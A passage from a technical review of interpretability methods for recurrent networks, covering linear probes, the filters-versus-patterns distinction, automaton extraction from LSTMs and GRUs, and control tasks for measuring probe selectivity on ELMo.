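recursive     0    5    5    0    0    2    2   −1   −1   −1    6   −1   −1
cumulative    0    5    5    5    5    3    3    6    6    6   −1   −1   −1
mode          +    +    −    −    −    −    +    +    −    −    −    −    +
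```

After the 3, the recursive strategy holds 2 − 3 = −1, while the cumulative strategy holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Both finish at −1, the value of the full expression.

Hupkes and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each row, using the GRU's 15 hidden values as input. They kept the probes linear so that each would only read out a value, not perform a complex computation of its own. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between the probe's values and the strategy's was 0.95 for the cumulative total and 0.52 for the recursive result. The probe for the mode was right 98 to 100 per cent of the time on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93 per cent with nine.

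The two strategies often hold the same value, so a correlation of 0.52 doesn't mean that the network half follows the recursive one. In a left-branching expression, where all the brackets open at the start, the strategies agree after every symbol. For (((8 − 5) + 2) − 4), both hold 8, then 3, then 5, then 1. The recursive probe would therefore show some correlation even if the network kept only a running total.

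The cumulative probes were very accurate on left-branching expressions but had low accuracy on right-branching ones, where all the brackets close at the end, as in (8 − (5 + (2 − 4))). The good fit on left-branching expressions doesn't favour the cumulative strategy over the recursive one, since both predict the same values there. Their predictions differ on right-branching expressions, where the cumulative probes did poorly. The case for the cumulative strategy therefore depends on expressions of mixed shape, which must make up most of a random sample with nine numbers.

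The unevenness is also the opposite of what the cumulative strategy would suggest. In a left-branching expression, a network using this strategy must repeatedly restore a stored mode before processing the next number. It never has to do this in a right-branching expression, because no number follows a closing bracket. Right-branching expressions should therefore be easier, yet the GRU's answers were much worse on them. These errors may account for some of the poor fit, since the probe's target is the correct total, which a network about to give a wrong answer probably doesn't represent.

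The probe's estimate also changed a little at every symbol, whereas the strategy's total jumps at each number and stays constant through brackets and operators. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that a strategy that takes in information more gradually would describe the network better, and they conclude only that the GRU roughly approximates the cumulative strategy.

Hupkes and colleagues write that if a probe predicts the sequence of values with high accuracy, this indicates that the information is "indeed computed by the network". Adi and colleagues instead drew a conclusion from failure. They held that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode that property, or at least not in a useful way. The rule of Hupkes and colleagues is harder to defend, because a classifier can predict sentence length from averaged word vectors even though nothing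 in them counts words. Later work questioned the rule because the probe may have learned the task itself and the network may not use the information the probe reads.

The comparison between the strategies is better supported than the rule. Both probes had the same form, the same 15 inputs and the same expressions, so if a linear probe could construct any sequence of values from the state, it should have predicted the recursive values about as well as the cumulative ones. The control is imperfect because the recursive values keep jumping back to zero and may be harder to express as a weighted sum. The comparison also covered only two strategies, and a third might have fitted better than either, particularly on right-branching expressions.

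### Why large weights do not locate a quantity

Hupkes and colleagues recommend looking at a probe's weights for more insight into what the network is doing. However, the cells with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that store the quantity being probed, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were concerned with brain recordings, where trusting the weights could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place, but their argument holds for any linear model, including a probe trained on LSTM states.

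Suppose an LSTM has two cells, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the quantity of interest, such as bracket depth, and d is something unrelated, such as position in the string. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly, since x1 − x2 = s. The weights are equally large even though x2 contains no information about s, because subtracting x2 removes d from x1.

The irrelevant cell can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ in their average value of x1 but not of x2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for x1 alone, 0.04 for x2 alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum, so x2 helps only by cancelling noise.

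Conversely, a cell that contains the quantity may have a small weight or none. If two cells hold identical copies of the depth, a lasso probe can put all the weight on one and none on the other. The weights of a lasso probe are therefore a poor guide to how many cells carry a quantity, which is another reason for caution about the sentiment unit.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they describe how to extract the quantity from the recording. The question of where the quantity appears has a different answer, which they call the activation pattern. It describes how each cell changes when the extracted quantity changes, and a formula converts filters into patterns:

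```
A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹              several probe outputs
a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)       one probe output
```

W holds the probe weights, with one column for each output. Σ_x and Σ_ŝ are the covariance matrices of the recorded states and the probe's outputs, respectively. If the probe has a single output, each cell's entry in the pattern is the covariance between that cell's state and the probe's estimate ŝ, divided by the variance of ŝ.

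Suppose that s and d in the first example are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. Then x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 for x1 and 1 − 1 = 0 for x2. Dividing by the variance of ŝ, which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that s is present only in x1. In the two-class example, the weights (1, 2) also give a pattern proportional to (1, 0).

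Filters and patterns have the same shape only if the recorded channels are uncorrelated. Haufe and colleagues say this is hardly ever true of brain data. It is also unlikely to be true of an LSTM's cells, because they all receive the same input and previous hidden state h.

For a least-squares probe, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each cell and the true label, so a researcher can compute its shape without fitting a probe. This amounts to the old search through single cells, but with a number for each cell instead of a colour. In the example with 100 entries, all of them would have about the same value in the pattern, and the researcher would see that the depth was spread out. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* makes a related criticism of the conversion.

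That 2023 paper points out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the probe's predictions. Two probes with different weights but identical predictions have identical patterns, so a pattern gives more information about the recorded states than about the probe.

A pattern from an inaccurate probe is unreliable, and *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) advises caution whenever decoding performance is low. Even a perfect probe can produce a misleading pattern if the quantities are correlated in the recording. This is because a pattern shows which cells vary with a quantity in the recorded sequences, and a cell can do that without storing the quantity. If the correlation between s and d is 0.5 instead of zero, the weights (1, −1) still recover s exactly, but the pattern becomes (1.5, 0.5). The second cell now seems to carry some of s, although it still contains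 only d.

The distinction also matters when removing a quantity from the state. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that removing the filter direction leaves information that another linear probe can recover, while removing the pattern direction leaves none. In the example with uncorrelated s and d, removing the filter direction (1, −1) leaves both cells equal to s/2 + d, and a new probe can still predict s with a correlation of 0.45. Removing the pattern direction (1, 0) leaves only d.

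## Automata extracted from gated networks, 2016 to 2022

Dividing a network's state space into boxes, as Giles and colleagues did, becomes impractical for larger networks. Splitting each unit's range in half gives 1,024 boxes for ten units, but more than a quadrillion for 50. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this method on GRUs with at least 50 units per layer. The search was still unfinished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, although ten states were enough for the languages the networks had learned.

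Clustering avoids this growth because the number of clusters doesn't depend on the number of units. Early studies of gated networks used clustering in different ways, and some didn't produce automata.

### Clusters of states in ordinary text

*Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, 2016) compares LSTM states with a hidden Markov model, which has a finite number of states, moves between them with fixed probabilities and produces an observation from each. Marzouk notes that a hidden Markov model is equivalent to a probabilistic finite automaton.

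One experiment fitted a 20-state hidden Markov model to the states of a trained LSTM, starting from k-means clusters. On held-out Shakespeare, the hidden Markov model's average log-likelihood was −2.74 per character, or a typical probability of 6.5 per cent for the correct next character. A 20-state model fitted directly to the text reached −2.50, or 8.2 per cent. Reducing the LSTM to 20 states therefore lost much of what it had learned about the next character.

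In another experiment, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained a ten-state hidden Markov model (HMM) on text, then trained a ten-unit LSTM to improve its predictions. They coloured passages of Shakespeare and Linux code by the HMM's states, and again by ten k-means clusters of the LSTM's states. Both colourings picked out spaces in Shakespeare, but the LSTM's punctuation cluster missed the commas. They concluded that the HMM and LSTM learn complementary features. However, they compared the colourings by eye and did not report how often the clusters and HMM states coincided. The LSTM only had to learn what the HMM had missed, so its clusters may differ from those of an LSTM trained alone.

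Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, trained a three-layer LSTM with 512 units per layer to predict the next character of *War and Peace*. They clustered the third layer's hidden states, h, with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions without a preset number of clusters and leaves stray points unassigned. The states from the first 50,000 characters formed 67 clusters, many of which grouped states by spelling. For example, one cluster contained states from the second letters of words beginning with "e".

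They then kept only the states at spaces and line breaks, where the network is about to predict the first letter of a word. The first 250,000 characters gave 70 clusters of these states. An automatic tagger labelled the word before each space with its part of speech. In the examples below, precision is the share of a cluster that has the tag, and recall is the share of words with that tag that fall in the cluster.

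| Words before the spaces | Part of speech | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| will, could, don't, just | modal verb | 59.2% | 89.9% |
| asked, replied, continued | past-tense verb | 100% | 4.5% |
| beautiful, polished, mournful | adjective | 84.4% | 4.1% |

The tagger mistook words such as "don't" for nouns, and Hiebert and colleagues estimated the true precision for modal verbs at about 80 per cent. They chose these clusters because they were interesting, not because they were typical. Of these clusters and a similar set based on the output gates, 71 per cent contained only one or two words or depended on the preceding punctuation.

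High precision is weak evidence that a state encodes grammar in such cases. A cluster containing only the word "the" has perfect precision for its part of speech, even if the state records only the last three letters. Another cluster contained the possessive "'s" but not the "'s" of "it's" and "that's", which looks more like grammar. But the letters before the apostrophe also differ between the two uses, so a memory for spelling might separate them too.

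### Transition counts and majority votes

Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, built complete automata from clusters. They recorded h on a validation set and grouped the states with k-means++, a version of k-means that spreads out the starting centres. A cluster became an accepting state if the network's classifier accepted its centre. They then counted transitions between clusters, and where a cluster and a symbol led to more than one cluster, they kept only the most frequent transition.

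They tested this on two tasks. The first was to pick out 0110 from the 16 four-bit strings, and the second was to reject any string containing 000. The networks had three layers of ten units each. The table gives the number of clusters at which the automaton first reached 100 per cent accuracy on the first task and 70 per cent on the second, averaged over five trials.

| Network | 0110, 100% accuracy | 000, 70% accuracy |
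|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14.6 | 31.8 |
| GRU | 11.2 | 159.4 |
| Minimal gated unit (one gate) | 6 | 13.6 |
| Simple recurrent network | 11 | 72.2 |

The GRU's 159.4 is an underestimate, because even 200 clusters were not enough in three of the five trials, and Hou and Zhou recorded those as 201. The minimal automaton that accepts only 0110 has six states, and the one that rejects strings containing 000 has four. The target of 70 per cent was also modest, since rejecting every string would score about 57 per cent if the bits are random and every length from 5 to 20 is equally common. The results are partly due to the networks, which did not learn the second task perfectly either.

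Hou and Zhou also trained networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative and reduced each network to two clusters. The LSTMs classified 72.0 per cent of reviews correctly on average. Their automata matched the LSTM's answer on 75.1 per cent of reviews and the correct answer on 66.9 per cent. But Hou and Zhou measured this agreement on the same 200 reviews they used to build the transition tables. The reviews contain thousands of different words, many of which probably occur only once, and for those words the table copies what the network did in one review. Agreement would probably be lower on new reviews, and the automaton has no transition for words that do not appear in the original 200.

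### What the majority vote discards

Rejecting strings that contain 000 is a task that shows how a conflict arises. Suppose a network solves it perfectly, but clustering merges the states after one 0 and after two 0s in a row. The clusters are A (the string so far does not end in 0), B (it ends in one or two 0s) and D (000 has occurred). Running all 32 five-bit strings through the network gives these transition counts.

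| From cluster | On symbol 0 | On symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 47 times | A 47 times |
| B | B 20 times, D 8 times | A 28 times |
| D | D 5 times | D 5 times |

Cluster B has a conflict on the symbol 0. After one 0, another 0 keeps the network in B, but after two 0s it takes the network to D. The majority vote keeps the first transition and discards the second, which accounts for only 8 of the 160 recorded transitions (5 per cent). The automaton can no longer reach D, so it accepts every string, including the eight of the 32 that the network rejects.

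One of the automata that Hou and Zhou drew for the 0110 task had four states with no connection to the rest, which they attribute to the discarded transitions.

Splitting B repairs the automaton. Let B1 hold the states after one 0 and B2 the states after two.

| From cluster | On symbol 0 | On symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | B1 47 times | A 47 times |
| B1 | B2 20 times | A 20 times |
| B2 | D 8 times | A 8 times |
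| D | D 5 times | D 5 times |

Every pair of cluster and symbol now leads to a single cluster, which gives the correct four-state automaton. A larger k might have produced the same split, but k-means places its centres by distance, regardless of conflicts, so it could equally have divided A, which had no conflicts.

### Splitting only where the network requires it

Weiss and colleagues use such conflicts to decide where to split. Their method builds on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 that learns an automaton by asking two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, requests a counterexample, which is a string the automaton misclassifies.

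The trained network can answer membership queries directly, because it classifies any string. An exact answer to an equivalence query would require comparing the network and the automaton on infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it:

1. L* proposes a minimal automaton based on the network's answers so far.
2. A second automaton comes from a partition of the network's states, which at first puts all of them in one cluster.
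3. The method explores the two automata in parallel and looks for strings on which they conflict.
4. It runs those strings through the network. If the proposal is wrong, L* receives a counterexample. If the partition is wrong, the method splits a cluster.
5. The process repeats until the two automata agree or time runs out.

In the example above, a correct proposal has different states for the strings 0 and 00, but the partition puts both in B. Appending another 0 distinguishes them, so the method runs 00 and 000 through the network. The network accepts 00 and rejects 000, so B must be split. If the network had accepted both, the proposal would have been wrong instead.

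The first split divides the state space along several dimensions at once, because a very coarse partition can too easily match an incorrect proposed automaton. Each later split adds exactly one cluster using a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the states on either side.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven small regular languages over two symbols. The fourth, for example, contains all strings without 000. They trained a GRU on each language, and the method extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. They also trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on random languages whose automata had 5 or 10 states. For 36 of these networks, the method finished within 30 seconds and recovered exactly the target language. In one LSTM experiment, it stopped too early, at a two-state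 automaton that matched the network poorly. This can happen because the method stops when its two automata agree, even if neither matches the network.

For a two-layer LSTM trained on balanced brackets mixed with letters, each proposed automaton was correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds, the automaton reached depth 8 and agreed with the network on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. When L* relied on random strings for counterexamples, it reached only depth 3. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced an automaton close to the correct one for depth 3, but it also accepted some unbalanced strings.

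The counterexamples can also reveal mistakes that an ordinary test misses. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The method soon produced a counterexample, "25.net", which the network accepted even though it has no @ sign. After 178 seconds, L* produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. K-means, again with up to 100 clusters, produced an automaton that rejected every string. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe this network.

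### Agreement with outputs and agreement with states

The figures of 99.98 per cent for the bracket LSTM and 75.1 per cent for the film reviews both measure output agreement, or how often the surrogate and the network classify a string the same way. State agreement instead requires the network's states to form groups that correspond to the surrogate's states and follow the same transitions.

A surrogate can have perfect output agreement and poor state agreement. For example, consider two networks that compute parity. The first is the two-unit network described earlier, whose states form one tight cluster for "even" and another for "odd". The second uses a cell state to count the 1s in its input, and a flexible classifier determines whether the count is even. Both networks are always correct, so the same two-state automaton describes their outputs.

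The automaton also describes the states of the first network well. In the second network, "even" corresponds to the cell values 0, 2, 4 and so on, and "odd" to the values in between. K-means with two clusters would separate low counts from high ones, so its clusters would not match the automaton's states. A linear probe could read the number of 1s from the second network's state but not from the first's, because two strings with the same parity soon lead the first network to almost the same state.

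The two standards can diverge only so far. As in the argument for Casey's theorem, a network that matches a minimal automaton on every string must end in different states after strings that are not equivalent. But its states after equivalent strings need not lie close together, and a clustering surrogate works only if they do.

The L* method is designed to match a network's outputs. Weiss and colleagues return the automaton that L* builds rather than the one from the partition, which was often less accurate. L* uses the network's outputs alone, and the partition only helps to find counterexamples. When extraction succeeds on both parity networks, it therefore returns the same automaton, however different their states are. The method can find errors such as "25.net", but it doesn't show how an LSTM arranges its memory.

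### Merging states, and training after the task is learned

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) began with a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for each prefix of the strings in a small sample. They merged two states only if the network gave the same output at both and its state vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99, meaning that they pointed in almost the same direction. They then minimised the resulting automaton in the usual way.

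The tests used simple recurrent networks with 100 tanh units, not gated ones. The similarity threshold of 0.99 suits such networks because training tends to push tanh units close to −1 or 1. If every unit is at one of those values, two different states differ in at least one of the 100 entries, so their similarity is at most 0.98 and the threshold keeps them apart.

The same rule would fail on the ideal bracket cell. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so the cell values 1 and 4 have a similarity of 1. The network also classifies the string as incomplete at both values, so the method would merge depth 1 with depth 4. Merrill and Tsilivis warn that for an LSTM their method may give only a finite approximation of more complex behaviour.

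On the first six Tomita languages, the method always found the correct automaton. On the seventh, it averaged 99.62 per cent accuracy and found the correct automaton in three of five runs. A k-means baseline with 20 clusters, which chose transitions by majority vote, also succeeded on the first six but scored 57.35 per cent on the seventh. Its smallest automaton for that language had a single state after minimisation, so it gave the same answer to every string.

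The networks classified every development string correctly after one or two passes through the training data, and Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about 20 more. On the sixth language, extraction needed far fewer sample strings after 20 passes than after two. On the first six languages, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall during training, although it sometimes rose sharply for a while. Development accuracy could not reflect this change because it was already perfect.

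The relevant count is the number of states before minimisation, because minimisation merges states that behave alike, however far apart their vectors are. If this count falls, vectors for equivalent strings have moved closer together. Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that the weights keep growing during training and push the units closer to −1 and 1, which removes small differences between states. Two networks with the same test score can therefore differ in how well their states cluster, and a researcher who stops training at the first perfect score may find a less orderly state space.

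### Networks with built-in clusters

The threshold that Zeng and colleagues added to their networks in 1993 forced the states into clusters, but it had no useful gradient for training. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, describe a smoother way to do this. Their network learns k vectors s₁ to s_k, called centroids, along with its other weights. At each step, it first computes a vector u as an ordinary network would, and then replaces it with a weighted average of the centroids:

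```
p_i = exp(u_t · s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_t · s_j / τ)
h_t = Σ_i p_i s_i
```

The weight p_i is larger for centroids that align better with u. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. As τ approaches zero, almost all the weight goes to one centroid, and h jumps from centroid to centroid. Wang and colleagues prove that a network without a cell state, such as a GRU, then behaves exactly like a finite automaton whose states are the centroids, so state agreement is part of the design.

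Wang and colleagues used τ = 1, where the proof doesn't apply, but the weights were still concentrated enough for the networks to behave almost like automata. They trained modified GRUs with 50 centroids on the five Tomita languages that an ordinary GRU learned perfectly within an hour. In all five cases, counting transitions and keeping the most frequent gave the correct minimal automaton. Each network used only as many of its 50 centroids as the automaton had states. As with the networks of Zeng and colleagues, these results are not evidence that an ordinary GRU forms such clusters.

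The proof doesn't cover an LSTM, because the cell state c can still take any value. Wang and colleagues trained a modified LSTM with peephole connections, which let the gates read c, on balanced brackets up to depth 5. Its hidden state h settled into two main states, one for accept and one for reject, while c held the depth. With the larger of two training sets, the modified LSTM misclassified 2.0 per cent of test strings with depth 20 and up to 1,000 symbols, compared with 54.3 per cent for an ordinary LSTM. With the smaller set, the error rates were 38.0 and 51.9 per cent, respectively.

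Clustering the h of this LSTM would give two very clear groups, "accept" and "reject", but the transitions out of "reject" would conflict, because a closing bracket leads to "accept" if one bracket is open and back to "reject" if several are. If h contains no trace of the depth, splitting the "reject" group cannot resolve the conflict, because h is the same after one open bracket as after four. Clustering h and c together would resolve it but, as with the ideal bracket cell, would need a cluster for every depth.

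## Untrained networks, control tasks and selectivity, 2018 to 2019

Hupkes and colleagues took an accurate probe as a sign that the network computes what the probe predicts. This inference assumes that the probe itself computes little. But a probe is trained on labelled examples, and if the state preserves the network's input, the probe may learn to compute the prediction from that input even when the network does not.

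In the sentence "She can open the can", the first "can" is a modal verb and the second is a noun. If a network's state records only the current word and the one before it, with no grammatical analysis, a flexible probe can still learn from enough labelled sentences that "can" is a verb after "she" and a noun after "the", and tag both correctly in new sentences. It could learn any other labelling of these word pairs just as well. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a state preserves all of its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A companion article, Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, gives the example of training a neural network to label a camera's pictures, which would not show that the camera had learned to classify images.

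### Probing an LSTM before training

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested how well a probe can do on a network that has learned nothing. They trained LSTMs to predict the next word, to translate, to reproduce a sentence or to predict the neighbouring sentences, and left another LSTM at its random initial weights. Their probe was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It received the hidden state h at each word of a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles and predicted either the word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, or its supertag, one of 1,327 categories that describe how a word can combine with the words around it.

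The table gives the probe's accuracy on the first LSTM layer. The trained network is a bidirectional language model, in which one LSTM reads forwards and another backwards. The baseline ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag in the labelled data.

| Task and share of labelled data | Baseline | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
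| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

With all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM came within three points of the trained one on parts of speech. It also beat the baseline on both tasks, so the probe must have used information about neighbouring words. With 1 per cent of the data, or about 400 sentences, the untrained LSTM fell below the baseline, while the trained one lost only 1.9 points on parts of speech.

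Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe recognises neighbouring words from the untrained state and memorises which tags go with which combinations. The probe needs many examples to do this, because most combinations are rare. To test the explanation, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state, choosing from about 1,000 words. The untrained LSTM outperformed every trained network on this task. Compared with the untrained LSTM, the trained language model let probes predict tags more accurately but identify nearby words less accurately, so memorised word combinations can't explain its lead in tagging.

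The amount of labelled data can also change which network seems to encode more grammar. With all the data, the first layer of the untrained LSTM scored higher on both tasks than the first layer of any of the eight autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce a sentence. With 1 per cent of the data, every autoencoder scored higher than the untrained LSTM on both tasks.

### Why random weights preserve recent words

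Zhang and Bowman drew the weights of the untrained LSTM at random from between −0.1 and 0.1 and set the biases to zero. With weights this small, the sums inside the gates are close to zero. Since σ(0) = 0.5, all three gates stay about half open, and the LSTM equations reduce approximately to:

```
c_t ≈ ½ c_{t-1} + ½ z_t  =  ½ z_t + ¼ z_{t-1} + ⅛ z_{t-2} + …
h_t ≈ ½ c_t
```

The candidate z is roughly a random pattern that depends on the current word. At the second "can" in the example sentence, the cell state c is about half the pattern for "can", plus a quarter of the pattern for "the", an eighth of the pattern for "open", and so on. Two random patterns of 500 numbers are nearly uncorrelated, so a probe can learn to recognise the words in this sum, and their weights indicate their order. A word ten steps back has about a thousandth of the weight of the current word, which is probably too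 little for a probe to recover it. In a bidirectional LSTM, the backward half holds a similar sum for the words that follow.

Engineers have long used this effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network's random weights fixed and train only a classifier that reads its states. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) discuss one kind of reservoir, the echo state network, in which the input history determines the state and the influence of older states fades. They say it is unclear whether random LSTMs have this property. The calculation above suggests that random LSTMs do if their weights are small enough.

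Wieting and Kiela fed trained word vectors into several kinds of random encoder and trained only a logistic regression on the outputs. Across ten sentence-level tasks, InferSent, a trained LSTM encoder, beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points. SkipThought, a recurrent encoder that had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, though it used older word vectors. Most of these systems' performance therefore came from the word vectors, not from what the encoders had learned about sentences.

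Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, found a similar problem with speech. Training one of their recurrent networks made only a minor difference to how well a linear probe could identify the speech sound at each moment. The difference was clear when they pooled the states over a whole utterance and probed for the sounds it contained. They conclude that it is crucial to report results for randomly initialised networks.

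An untrained baseline shows how much training adds to a probe's score, but not how much the probe itself contributes to the score on a trained network, because trained and untrained networks preserve the input differently in their states. Neighbouring words were harder to identify in the states of Zhang and Bowman's trained LSTMs than in those of untrained ones, but a probe might still recognise enough of them to memorise many tags.

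### A labelling that only the probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang developed a direct test of what a probe can memorise from trained states. They applied it to ELMo, a language model that Peters, Neumann and colleagues built from two layers of bidirectional LSTMs (*Deep contextualized word representations*, 2018). Within each layer, the forward LSTM learns to predict the next word and the backward LSTM the previous one. Joining their hidden states gives 1,024 numbers per word in each layer. Below both layers, ELMo computes a vector for each word from its spelling alone.

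The test is called a control task. For parts of speech, it works as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus. A word type is a distinct word, however often it occurs.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, with common tags more likely, so that the tags are about as frequent as in the real task.
3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag drawn for its type, regardless of context, in both the training and the test sentences.
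4. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same states to predict these tags, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

In the example sentence, the random draw might give these tags:

| Word | She | can | open | the | can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | modal verb | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control tag | adverb | plural noun | preposition | verb | plural noun |

ELMo can't have learned the control tags, because they are random. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word from its state and memorising the tag for that word. The best possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus whatever guessing adds for the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags minus the accuracy of the control probe.

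The results below are for ELMo's first layer. The default probes had no restrictions, and all the probes in the table trained on 39,832 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, default (1,000 hidden units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
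| MLP, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The default MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Its low selectivity shows that it had the capacity to memorise most of the real tags, but not that it did so. The linear probe could also memorise a great deal, since it predicted 71.2 per cent of the random tags correctly. Using linear probes, as Hupkes and colleagues did, therefore reduces the risk of memorisation but does not remove it.

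Memorising single words gives only limited accuracy on the real task. Zhang and Bowman's baseline, which does just that, scored about 90 per cent on the same corpus. Both of Hewitt and Liang's default probes scored about seven points higher, so they must also have used some information about context.

An expressive probe can also combine separate pieces of information into a category that the network may not represent. Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten default linear probes and ten default MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, such as the adjective "rental" in "rental equipment". But they often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detects signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately and then combines them, which is harder for a linear probe.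 If so, the MLP's labels for these words result from the probe's computation rather than ELMo's.

### Which restrictions on the probe help

Limiting the size of the probe worked well for parts of speech. The default linear probe computes a score for each tag directly from the 1,024 numbers in the state. A rank-10 probe first reduces the state to ten weighted sums and computes every score from those. This restriction lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 on the control tags. Reducing the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten lowered accuracy by 0.1 and 12.2 points, respectively.

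The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. The two smaller probes each have about 10,700 weights, but the ten-unit MLP predicted 80.6 per cent of the control tags and the smaller linear probe only 64.0 per cent. The ten-unit MLP also memorised more than the default linear probe, which has about 46,000 weights.

Training the probe on only 4,000 or 400 sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech. The idea, which Hewitt and Liang took from Zhang and Bowman, is that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate label for every word. But part of the gain is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer of the test words, which lowers the best possible accuracy on the control task.

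Weight decay, which penalises large weights as ridge regression does, also helped at some strengths. But the right strength was hard to predict, and Hewitt and Liang found it by trying several values and measuring selectivity for each.

Dropout was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time. It sets a random share of a probe's inputs or hidden units to zero at each training step. Dropping 40 per cent made the linear probe more selective but the MLP slightly less so, and other shares did not reliably help the MLP. Stopping training early made little difference to selectivity in part-of-speech tagging.

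Researchers usually add such restrictions to bring a probe's test accuracy closer to its training accuracy. Narrowing that gap is not enough to prevent memorisation, because a probe that has memorised the tags of common words does well on both the training and test sets.

### A control for grammatical links

Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "She can open the can", the head of "the" is the second "can". For the control task, they chose at random whether each word type would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

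This task requires a probe that takes two states at a time. A bilinear probe scores each possible head j for word i as h_j·(A h_i), where A is a matrix of learned weights, and chooses the word with the highest score.

| Probe | Real heads | Control heads | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
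| MLP, with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The paper's discussion gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe, but the results table lists this figure for the probe with dropout. The default probe is therefore much less selective than the discussion suggests. Dropout can also greatly increase selectivity for one kind of probe and task, even though it did little for the part-of-speech MLP.

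The default MLP was 3.3 points more accurate than the default bilinear probe on real heads. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, so an MLP may be the better choice if the researcher restricts it with selectivity in mind.

ELMo's states may contain information about heads despite the selectivity of −0.7. The control task needs only the identity of the word, while the real task depends on the whole sentence and can therefore be harder. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes for the length and depth of grammatical links also had negative selectivity throughout the training of two language models, partly because the control labels were easier to decode than the real ones. A selectivity of 26 on one task and 6 on another therefore doesn't show that the network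 represents the first property better.

### Two layers, two rankings

Several studies had found that part-of-speech probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that in a four-layer version, the accuracy of linear probes fell steadily from 97.36 per cent on the first layer to 96.58 per cent on the fourth. Peters and colleagues described the lower layers as modelling aspects of syntax and the higher ones as capturing meaning in context.

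Hewitt and Liang compared both layers of the standard ELMo with an untrained bidirectional LSTM that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The control accuracies in the table are calculated from the other two columns.

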